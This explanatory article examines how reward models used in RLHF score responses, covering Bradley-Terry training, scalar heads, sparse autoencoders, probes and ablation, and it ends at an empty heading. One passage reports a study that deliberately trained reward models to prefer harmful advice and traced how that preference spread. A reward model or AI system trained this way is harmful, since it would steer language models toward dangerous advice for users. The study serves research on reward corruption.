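# Whether reward models use features separate from those used to classify inputs

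## What is a reward model, and what is a feature inside one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, as an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots and other language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

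To score a response, a reward model has to represent what the response contains, such as a refusal, a wrong date, a web address or flattery, and convert that information into a higher or lower score. Researchers who study the insides of reward models want to know whether the same internal quantities do both jobs, or whether training on human preferences produces a second set devoted to evaluation. The answer matters to anyone trying to find out why a reward model gave a response a particular score.

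### From comparisons to a score

Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can pick the better of two answers, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that this is often easier and more reliable than scoring each one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, took a method that earlier researchers had used for continuing and summarising text and applied it to a much broader range of requests. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy. Once trained on such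 pairs, a reward model can score any number of new responses without a human present.

The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, its base model, which has usually already learned to follow instructions. A language model has two parts, in the description that *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives. The backbone turns text into a hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. An unembedding matrix then turns the hidden state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers discard the unembedding matrix and attach a scalar head, which is a single weight vector w of the same length as the hidden state. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

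r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the response and b is a constant. The dot means that each entry of w multiplies the matching entry of h, and the products are added up. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, took apart, w and h have 4,096 entries each and the backbone has 32 layers.

The head reads the last token because these networks process text from left to right, so only the final position can use information from the whole response. This last token, often an end-of-text marker, is the scored token.

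Training normally changes the backbone as well as the head, as *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. If developers trained only w, the reward model could use only what the base model already represented. Because preference training can change the whole network, it could in principle create new features at any layer.

### One pair, worked through

The training objective comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, the probability depends only on a difference:

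P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

Huo and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. Response A says they are the powerhouses of the cell and generate energy through respiration. Response B is longer and says they translate messenger RNA into proteins, which is mostly done by ribosomes elsewhere in the cell. A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B gave A a reward of 1.23 and B a reward of −0.92. The difference is 2.15, and σ(2.15) is about 0.90, so the model predicts that a person would prefer A about 90% of the time. The loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. Had the annotator chosen B, the loss would have been about 2.26,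 and training would have changed the rewards much more, moving them towards each other.

The 1.23 means very little on its own. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the difference at 2.15 and the loss unchanged. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a biology question and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to a cooking question also leaves the loss unchanged, because both responses in a preference pair share their prompt. A response with a reward of 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device". The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift the rewards so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

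The size of a reward difference is meaningful within a model, since doubling both rewards in the example would raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. But the units vary widely between models. Nadaf measured the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on four kinds of test pair and found gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 units for the Skywork model, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, another open model. An intervention that moves the reward by half a point would therefore be minor in Skywork but at least five times the average gap in ArmoRM.

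There is also a consequence for what can count as a reason for a preference. The constant b cancels within a pair, which leaves

r_A − r_B = w · (h_A − h_B)

so anything that the two hidden states have in common drops out. Both hidden states probably encode the fact that the text is about cell biology. If they encode it equally, it can't directly explain why A beat B.

Huo and colleagues point out that when response A is both more accurate and shorter than response B, the scores alone don't show whether A scored higher because of its accuracy, its brevity or both. Training labels don't record the reason for a preference either. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the loss uses only the fact that one response won, so the model has to infer which quality mattered from statistical patterns across similar examples. If accurate answers in the data also tend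 to be short, a reward model can learn to reward shortness. Researchers examine the inside of reward models partly to catch this kind of error.

### Features as directions

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the stream. The hidden state at the scored token is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of these components, of which a 32-layer model has 64. If we set aside a normalisation step just before the head, the reward is also a sum, because the head is linear, and each component's share is the dot product of its contribution with w. A calculation that divides up the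 reward this way, without changing the model, is called an attribution.

The direction of w is the reward direction. At the last layer, a change in the hidden state at right angles to w does not affect the reward. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions therefore has 4,095 in which the model could hold information about a response without affecting the score. In earlier layers, a change at right angles to w can affect the reward, because later layers can convert it into a change along w.

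Interpretability researchers mostly work from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, the space of all possible hidden states. Such a direction is called a feature, and its strength on a text is how far the activation extends in that direction. Suppose, for illustration, that RM-Mistral-7B has a feature for false scientific claims, with strength 5 on Response B and 0 on Response A. This would be an input feature because it tracks what the text contains. It would also be a scoring feature if removing or changing it altered the reward.

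Features are hard to find because there seem to be far more of them than dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to store the extra features. If that is right, a single entry of the hidden state will usually mix many features, so looking at entries one by one won't reveal the false-claims direction.

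Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for separating the mixture. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength, which can be zero but never negative. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so that most strengths are zero on any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One feature was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images,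 although the SAE was trained only on text.

The method loses information. Its reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Not finding a feature in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Finding one is also weak evidence about how the model behaves. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of a deception feature, because representing the concept of lying is different from lying.

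An SAE trained on a reward model's last layer also lets us calculate how much each feature adds to the reward, which is the feature's strength times w · d. If w · d were −0.2 for the imagined false-claims feature, the feature would add 5 × −0.2 = −1.0 to Response B's reward, a little under half of the 2.15 gap.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain particular information. To test for false claims, researchers would collect several thousand responses labeled for correctness, run them through the frozen reward model, and train the probe on the hidden states at the scored token. Huo and colleagues did this for correctness and five other qualities, with about 9,800 to 14,700 training examples for each. If the probe does well on new responses, the information is present. The head may still not use it, because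 the probe learns its own direction, which may be at right angles to w.

Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what the score depends on. Ablation means removing a feature or component during the forward pass (the computation from text to reward) and measuring the change in reward. For example, one could set the false-claims feature to zero while the model processes Response B. If B's reward rose from −0.92 to 0.08, the feature would have been lowering it by a full point, and the predicted preference for A would fall from 0.90 to about 0.76. If the reward did not change, either the feature registers the error without influencing the score, or another part of the network carries the same information and compensates for the loss.

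Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different text instead of with zero. Here one would take the feature's value, or a whole component's output, from the run on Response A and insert it into the run on Response B. Nadaf notes that preference pairs suit this method well because each contains a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Patching from the rejected response into the chosen one tests whether a component is necessary for the high reward, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient. Both zeroing and patching can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, which makes the resulting reward hard to interpret.

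Attribution and intervention can produce different results for the same component. For a feature at the last layer, the results are arithmetically the same, apart from the effect of normalisation. For a feature in an earlier layer, later layers may compensate for its removal or amplify a small change. When Nadaf ranked the components of two reward models by attribution and by patching, which is a form of intervention, the first ranking failed to predict the second. He used only one preference pair for each quality, so the exact correlations are unreliable, but the result is reason enough to want evidence from an intervention for any claim that a feature causes a score.

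### Other kinds of reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) still describes the Bradley-Terry model with a scalar head as the most common kind of reward model. Among the other kinds, multi-objective models such as ArmoRM score a response on separate qualities (19 in its case) and combine the scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so they have no single reward direction. Developers also use outcome and process reward models for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Outcome models predict correctness at every token, and process models predict it at the end of every step.

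Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still defines an implicit reward for each response, which is the response's log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the model before training, with the difference multiplied by a constant. The reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels within any pair. This reward depends on the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, and there is no vector w onto which to project a feature.

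A language model can also give its judgement in words. A developer gives it two responses and written instructions, and it writes an explanation and then a verdict. These judges don't clearly outperform scalar models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one correct response out of four. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork had the highest average, 84.1, ahead of a specialised 72-billion-parameter judge at 82.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, although Gemini led the Skywork model on mathematics by 89.8 to 77.6. The judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

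Scalar reward models are a smaller part of training now than when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert describes RLHF as now one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, combines both sources of reward in its last stage. Researchers are still working on scalar models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines them with judges that write out their reasoning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents the scalar head as the standard design, in models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The leading companies don't publish their full training recipes, so it's hard to tell how heavily they rely on scalar models.

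They don't release the reward models they use in training either, and every method that uses activations or weights needs access to both. Almost all the mechanistic evidence therefore comes from open models with a scalar head and about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Nadaf's two models each have 8 billion. He has proposed repeating the measurements on models of up to 340 billion but has not yet done so.

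## What would it mean for scoring features to be separate?

Every scalar head defines a reward direction, even one with random weights and no preference training. We therefore can't tell whether a model has special features for scoring by finding a reward direction in its last layer. Models can differ in how and at which layer information about a response gets onto that direction.

Researchers who study language models already use a similar distinction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score, for how well a feature's direction matches the tokens that activate it, and an output score, for its effect on what the model writes. A feature can track the input well and still be a poor way to change the output. For example, one feature fired strongly on the token "primary" and had a high input score of 0.82, but turning it up did not steer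 the text usefully, and at high strength the model just repeated the word "school". Features with high output scores steered much better.

### Three accounts

The simplest possibility is that the head weighs input features directly. The backbone represents a URL or harmful advice much as the base model did, and w gives each feature a positive or negative weight. On this direct-weighing account, the scoring features are input features, and preference training mostly sets the weights.

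Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that works this way by design. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed the later layers, and put a linear head on the SAE's feature strengths, so the reward is exactly a weighted sum of those strengths. They froze the part of the SAE that computes the strengths but kept training the layers below it on preference pairs. The texts that activate a given feature could therefore shift during training, so even this model isn't a pure case.

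In the purest case, the base model would stay unchanged and only a scoring head would be trained. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried this by freezing a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and training a small nonlinear head on 400,000 preference pairs. The result picked the preferred response in 63.8% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.1% when they trained the whole model. On MT-Bench, a different set of human judgements, the scores were closer, at 69.5% and 71.2%. The base model's last layer evidently holds much of the information a reward model needs, but not all of it. The rest may have been in earlier layers, which the head didn't receive as input.

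On the reshaping account, training moves the input features themselves. The model keeps a feature for harmful advice, but the feature's direction shifts so that it leans further towards w or away from it. The Bradley-Terry loss provides a mechanism. If p is the probability that the model gives to the chosen response winning, then the loss falls fastest when the two hidden states move like this:

h_chosen moves by +η(1 − p) w, and h_rejected moves by −η(1 − p) w

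where η is a small step size. Training can only change the hidden states by changing the backbone's weights, so the actual movement will be messier. But everything the backbone learns from a preference pair reaches it through w. Yang and colleagues worried about this because w usually starts out random, and earlier theoretical work had shown that a random head can distort the features from pretraining. They kept the original unembedding matrix and trained it to generate text alongside the reward head. This raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 73.4% to 79.8%. The improvement fits the distortion story, though the extra training could have helped for other reasons.

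Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found more direct signs of reshaping when they trained two Skywork reward models to prefer harmful advice. The head was free to change, but its direction hardly moved (the cosine between old and new was above 0.99997). Instead, the hidden states rotated until harmful responses were at a smaller angle to w than sound ones. Puri and Prakash caution that the head may have stayed still because of their learning rate and single pass through the data.

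A feature can rotate without becoming a new feature. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four families of language model. Probes trained on the base model did about as well on two later versions of it, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. A rotation of that size can greatly change a feature's effect on the reward. If a feature starts at right angles to w and rotates 35° towards it, its cosine with w rises from 0 to sin 35°, or about 0.57. The feature would go from having no influence on the score to having a strong one, while still detecting the same thing.

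The remaining possibility is that earlier layers combine the input features into an evaluative variable, a quantity that represents how good the response is but not why. They write this variable to its own direction, and the head reads only that direction. Scoring features would then be separate from input features, at least after the layer where the variable appears.

Reshaping features can amount to computing an evaluative variable if it goes far enough. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks to predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph. By the end of training, the last-layer hidden states had collapsed onto the space spanned by the head's weights. When the network predicts only one number, that space is a line, so the hidden state carries the prediction and almost nothing else.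 Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same collapse below the last layer. In such a network, a line that tracks the output exists several layers before the head, and we could equally say that the features have all rotated onto it or that the network has computed an evaluative variable.

Reward models may never collapse completely. Both groups studied image networks and small multilayer perceptrons trained on numerical targets, and Andriopoulos and colleagues saw no collapse without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the Llama-based model that Puri and Prakash used, before they altered it, the average hidden states for sound and harmful advice were at angles of 78° and 93° to w. Complete collapse would have put them near 0° or 180°.

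Whether or not scoring features are separate, a reward model has to combine some features before its linear head. For example, people tend to like refusals of dangerous requests and dislike refusals of harmless ones. A linear head can't express this with one feature for "refusal" and another for "dangerous request". When two responses to the same prompt are compared, the request feature cancels if both hidden states encode it equally, and the weight on refusal would have to be positive for some prompts and negative for others. An earlier layer must therefore compute something like "refuses a dangerous request". That is still an input feature, because it describes what the text contains. An evaluative variable would have the same value for a good refusal and an equally good recipe.

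### The reward as a sum over features

We can make the accounts more precise by putting an SAE's approximation of the last hidden state, h ≈ c + Σ f_i d_i (where c is the constant part), into the formula for the reward, w · h + b. This gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i) + (w · c + b)

The bracket at the end cancels within a preference pair:

r_A − r_B ≈ Σ (f_i in A − f_i in B)(w · d_i)

A feature therefore contributes to a preference at the last layer only if its strength differs between the responses and its direction is not at right angles to w. Nadaf includes this decomposition in *reward-lens* but has not yet run it on a real reward model.

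The approximation can fail in three ways. An SAE's reconstruction error may be small compared with the hidden state but still have a large effect on the reward if it lies along w. The normalisation step before the head divides by the size of the hidden state, so removing one feature slightly rescales the others. The hidden state also may not be a sparse sum of features. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters and got much worse results in the later layers. They suggested that late layers, especially in a reward model, might not be sparse combinations of features.

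An evaluative variable could cause this problem because it would have some value on nearly every response, positive for good ones and negative for bad ones, whereas an SAE is designed for features that are zero most of the time and never negative. The SAE might represent the variable with two features that point in opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found such pairs in language models, among the features that are active on a large share of tokens. In a reward model, a frequently active pair with large values of w · d would be a reasonable place to look for an evaluative variable.

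The formula is compatible with all three accounts. It divides the reward among the directions in the last layer, whether those directions describe the text or evaluate it.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose there are just three input features. Their directions d1, d2 and d3 have length one and are at right angles to each other. The first stands for a URL, the second for harmful advice and the third for answering the question. A user asks how to treat a minor burn and gets three responses, with these feature strengths:

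| Response | URL (f1) | Harmful advice (f2) | Answers the question (f3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it under cool water | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with a link | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Put butter on it | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Model A weighs the features directly, with

w = −d1 − 3d2 + 2d3

The butter response gets −3 for harmful advice and +2 for answering the question, for a total of −1.

In Model B, an earlier layer computes

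g = −f1 − 3f2 + 2f3

and writes it to a new direction d4, at right angles to the other three. The head is simply w = d4, so the reward is g. The three input features are still in the residual stream, but the head ignores them.

The value of g does not show why a response got its score. It equals 1 for the response with a link, and it would also equal 1 for a response with no link that only half answered the question (f3 = 0.5). Anyone who inspected w in Model A could see that the model penalises URLs, but in Model B they would find only d4, which is high for responses that the model scores highly.

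The two models give the same reward to every possible response, so comparing their scores can't distinguish them. A language model trained against either one would get the same signal. A probe for harmful advice can't distinguish them either, because d2 is present in the last layer of both models and the probe will succeed on both.

Ablation does distinguish the two models. If we remove d2 from the last layer while the model processes the butter response, Model A's reward rises from −1 to 2, but Model B's stays at −1 because g already includes the penalty. If we remove d2 before Model B computes g, both rewards rise to 2.

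So whether Model B has separate scoring features depends on the layer. Harmful advice is a scoring feature in the early layers and only an input feature in the last one. A claim about whether a reward model has separate scoring features is therefore incomplete unless it names a layer. The answer probably depends on the layer in real networks too. Sun and colleagues report that the frequently active features in language models track the structure of the text in early layers, track its meaning in the middle layers, and signal the output at the end.

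### Why a small cosine is weak evidence

The cosine between a feature's direction and w measures how closely the two line up, from −1 through 0 (right angles) to 1. In Model B every input feature has a cosine of 0 with w. But a small cosine does not necessarily mean that a feature plays little part in scoring.

But the cosine shrinks as the number of scoring features grows, even if every one of them matters. Suppose w is a sum of k orthogonal feature directions of length one, each with a weight of +1 or −1. By Pythagoras, the length of w is √k. The dot product of w with any one of the directions is +1 or −1, so

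cosine = ±1/√k

With 4 features the cosine has a magnitude of 0.5, and with 100 it is 0.1, an angle of about 84°. All 100 are scoring features, because removing any one changes the reward by that feature's full strength. Each is nearly at right angles to w, even though the model weights its input features directly.

This holds even if the weights are unequal. For any set of orthogonal directions, the squared cosines with w add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of the directions can have a cosine of 0.3 or above, and at most 100 can have one of 0.1 or above. In Model A the three cosines are −0.27, −0.80 and 0.53, and their squares add up to exactly 1.

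It is better to compare a cosine with the value expected by chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, so a cosine of 0.1 is about six times the chance value. Riggs and Brinkmann similarly described a cosine of 0.14 between two features in their reward model as low but still significant in a space of that size. One feature was for repeated text and the other for punctuation after repeated text. Nadaf measured cosines from 0.25 to 0.34 for six concepts in Skywork, which are even further from chance.

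The cosine also leaves out how strong a feature gets. A feature with a cosine of 0.05 and a strength of 40 moves the reward more than three times as much as one with a cosine of 0.3 and a strength of 2.

Large cosines can be more informative than small ones. If 20 features each had a cosine of 0.4 with w, their squares would add up to 3.2, but the total for orthogonal directions can't exceed 1. The features would have to share a component along w, as they would if training had turned them all towards it. A total slightly above 1 would mean little, because a dictionary has far more features than the space has dimensions (16 times as many in the model that Zhang and colleagues built), so SAE features are never exactly orthogonal.

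### What each account predicts

Researchers have four main ways to compare the accounts. The predictions below assume that a model fits only one account, but a real model could easily mix them. For instance, it could weigh URLs directly while using an evaluative variable for several kinds of error.

| Measure | Direct weighing | Reshaping | Evaluative variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of last-layer scoring features that are also input features | High | High | Low |
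| Cosine of input features with w | Often small but above chance, with directions unchanged from the base model | Larger than for the same features in the base model, possibly for many features at once | Near chance, with one other direction near 1 |
| Removing an input feature at successive layers | Changes the reward all the way to the last layer | Changes the reward all the way to the last layer | Changes the reward only before the variable exists |
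| Taking a direction from pairs that differ in one quality and testing it on pairs that differ in another | Fails | Partly works | Works |

Researchers measure the overlap between feature sets by listing the features that track content (input features) and those that change the reward (scoring features), then counting how many are on both lists. The usual statistic, Jaccard overlap, divides that count by the number of features on at least one list. This can mislead here because the result can be low even when every scoring feature is also an input feature. For example, if a model has 50 input features and its only scoring features are 20 of those, the Jaccard overlap is 0.4. The share of scoring features that are also input features, 100% in this example, is a better measure of whether the scoring features are separate.

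Scoring features have to be identified through interventions. Researchers usually rank features by their correlation with a behaviour, but according to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), this correlation doesn't measure how much editing a feature would change the output.

Even a careful comparison can understate the overlap, because one kind of content may be spread over several features. Riggs and Brinkmann found separate features for different parts of a web address, such as "https", the slash and ".com". If one of these were on the first list and another on the second, the measured overlap would be zero even though both features are about URLs.

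Cosines measured on the finished reward model can't distinguish direct weighing from reshaping, because the angle between w and d is the same whether w has turned towards d or d has turned towards w. To tell which happened, researchers need to find the same feature in the base model and check whether its direction has moved.

The most direct test for an evaluative variable is to ablate a feature at each layer, but the feature must be found again each time because its direction can change between layers. If ablating it at a late layer has no effect on the score, the model may have already computed an evaluation, or it may contain a second copy of the feature's information.

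Of the two kinds of transfer, transfer across subjects is much less useful for distinguishing the three accounts. Puri and Prakash trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in medicine or finance, and the preference spread to seven other subjects, including law and home safety. All three accounts allow for this as long as the model uses one feature for harmful advice across subjects. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives a general reason to expect this spread. When a reward model has a linear head, training on one response affects others mainly according to how similar their hidden states are.

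Testing whether a direction learned from one quality transfers to another is more revealing. Subtracting the hidden state of the butter response from that of the plain cool-water response gives a direction for telling better responses from worse ones. In Model A this direction is −d2, which can't rank the plain response against the one with a link, because neither contains harmful advice. In Model B it is −d2 + 3d4, which correctly ranks the plain response higher, because both comparisons involve g. Reshaping falls in between. If the URL and harmful-advice features had each rotated 35° away from w, their cosine would be about 0.33, and a direction learned from one would partly transfer to the other.

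## Does preference training build new features or reuse existing ones?

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs on a reward model made from the language model GPT-J. They conjectured that preference training creates few features from scratch and that a reward model mostly reuses concepts its base model learned in pretraining, although the features might "change a bit" or combine in new ways. They called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. They had SAEs only for the reward model, so they couldn't compare its features with GPT-J's.

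The conjecture is compatible with all three accounts, because a reward model could weigh the base model's features directly, reshape them slightly, or combine them into a new evaluative variable. The conjecture only rules out a reward model whose scoring features mostly detect things the base model didn't represent at all. Evidence that a reward model reuses the base model's features therefore doesn't show that it scores with them directly.

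### An early comparison on small models

In a 2023 pilot, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues compared SAE features from before and after fine-tuning in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 to 410 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to continue film reviews with text that scored highly for emotional tone. A script calculated each score by adding up the values of the words in the text, taken from a published word list.

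The researchers picked the layers whose weights had changed most and trained two SAEs of different sizes on each. SAEs find somewhat different features each time they are trained, so the researchers kept only the features that both SAEs found and had GPT-4 describe them. At all three model sizes, the descriptions from the fine-tuned model contained more of the emotionally loaded words than those from the base model. In another run, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward for the smallest Pythia. Of 50 features from the fine-tuned model, 21 were described as being about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 from the base model.

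A gap of 21 to 13 is weak evidence, since samples of this size would differ by that much by chance about 9% of the time. The descriptions are also unreliable because, as Marks and colleagues point out, all the text came from film reviews, so GPT-4 couldn't distinguish a feature for negative opinions in general from one for negative opinions of films.

The pilot also did not examine reward models. It fine-tuned language models using rewards from a script or a separate classifier, and the researchers hoped to find traces of the reward that the language models had absorbed. They matched features between two dictionaries for the same model, but not between the base model and the fine-tuned one. A film-opinion feature in the fine-tuned model could therefore be new, or it could be an old feature that GPT-4 described differently.

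### Building a reward from a frozen language model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, asked whether the features of a language model are good enough to score responses without any change to the model. They left the language model frozen and used SAEs that other groups had already trained and released. They ran chosen and rejected responses through the model and took the hidden state at the last token, at a single layer. For every SAE feature they then calculated

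separation = (share of chosen responses that activate it) − (share of rejected responses that activate it)

A feature that was active on 60% of the chosen responses and 15% of the rejected ones would have a separation of 0.45. The researchers kept the 128 features with the highest separations and the 128 with the lowest, then projected each hidden state onto the directions of these features, which turned every response into a list of 256 numbers.

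The only part that Liu and colleagues trained was a small network that converts the list into a score. It has one hidden layer and about 0.13 million parameters. The four reward models they compared it with, including a standard scalar model, each had between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters.

All the models learned from about 1,000 labeled examples for each of three tasks: safety, truthfulness and responses to adversarial prompts. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model, SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the other models on safety and adversarial prompts. The researchers then used each reward model to filter training data for DPO, discarding the pairs it ranked in the wrong order. Language models trained on the filtered data favoured the safer response in 79.9% of test pairs with SparseRM as the filter and 78.7% with the standard scalar model,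 compared with 78.1% with no filter.

The controls are more informative than these comparisons. The table gives the small scoring network's accuracy, in percent, when it received different information from the same layer.

| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto the 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
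| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Replacing the SAE features' directions with random ones lowered scores by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. Information about safety and truthfulness is evidently spread so widely through the hidden state that an arbitrary set of directions picks up most of it. A projection also measures everything in the hidden state that lies along a feature's direction, including parts of other features, so it differs from the feature's strength. When the network received the feature strengths instead of projections, it did about as well as with random directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the language model already contains the necessary information, but weaker evidence that a reward model would use these particular SAE features.

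The tasks also favoured a frozen model. Each tested a fairly narrow quality, and 1,000 examples is a small set for fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model. On general preference data, Yang and colleagues' frozen Gemma model scored about eight points below the fully trained version. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and layers, but a frozen model may be adequate for judging a single quality and still fall short on human preferences in general.

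"Existing" features also may not come from pretraining alone. Liu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which Google and Meta had already trained partly on human preferences. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, however, they used SAEs that Google had trained on the version without instruction tuning. These SAEs still worked well. The language model trained with this SparseRM as its filter scored 79.5% on the safety test, compared with 77.9% for the standard scalar model.

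### A pretrained dictionary inside a reward model

SARM, a reward model built by Zhang and colleagues, provides a test on broader preference data. They trained its SAE on 50 million sequences of web text, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would summarise passages rather than represent single words. They then froze the SAE's encoder, which computes the feature strengths, and trained the layers below it and the linear head on Skywork's set of about 80,000 preference pairs. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active on a response.

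This version has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. An ordinary Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained on the same preference data, scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. So making the reward a weighted sum of SAE features didn't noticeably harm accuracy, although the best model Malik and colleagues tested scored about ten points higher.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. The score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained dictionary helped, but the model without it still scored higher than ArmoRM. The lower layers may have adapted to whichever directions the next layer used, or random directions may capture much of the relevant information, as they did in SparseRM.

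The researchers also varied the layer at which they attached the SAE, using a smaller Llama model with 28 layers. SARM scored 36.2 when they kept the first 7 layers, 62.5 with the first 14, and 62.9 with all 28. The lower half of the network was apparently enough to produce features that a linear head could use. This doesn't show that those features existed before preference training, because the researchers trained every layer they kept.

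### Do SARM's feature labels still hold?

Freezing the encoder doesn't freeze the meaning of its features. Leaving aside the rule that only the strongest features stay active, the encoder computes the strength of feature i as

f_i = e_i · (h − c)

where the vectors e_i and c are fixed and h is the hidden state that the lower layers produce. If preference training moves h by an amount δ on some kind of text, the strength changes by e_i · δ, although the SAE itself has not changed.

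The loss gives training a reason to make such changes, as it does in an ordinary reward model. If w_i is the head's weight on feature i, training pushes the hidden state of a rejected response in the direction

−(w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + …)

with the sum running over the active features. This weakens features with positive weights and strengthens those with negative weights. Imagine a feature that originally responded to slang and got a negative weight because annotators disliked slang. Training could raise its strength on other disliked responses that contain a little slang, and eventually the feature would respond partly to slang and partly to bad answers in general.

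Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features after preference training, using texts that activated them in the finished reward model, SARM. The labels therefore don't show whether the same features responded to the same texts in the original Llama model, and the researchers report no comparison of the two. Running a set of responses through both models and correlating each feature's activation strengths would take little compute. Training lasted only about 470 updates at a low learning rate, which makes a complete change of meaning unlikely for most features, but nobody has measured how much they changed.

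The labels mostly match the signs of the head's weights. A feature labeled as harmful actions and advice, which fired on text about credit card theft and deleting evidence of hacking, had a weight of −0.00088, while one labeled as calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080. But some of the examples don't fit their labels well. The feature labeled as derogatory and offensive fired on a joke about national stereotypes and also on advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases. These passages have little in common except that an annotator might mark both down. The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

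Other features look more like plain detectors of content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a profanity feature fired on a description of a foul-mouthed robot and also on someone's decision to stop cussing. It seems to track the topic whether or not the speaker approves of swearing. SARM may well contain both input features and features that have become partly evaluative, but two or three examples per feature aren't enough to tell how many there are of each.

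### Editing the head

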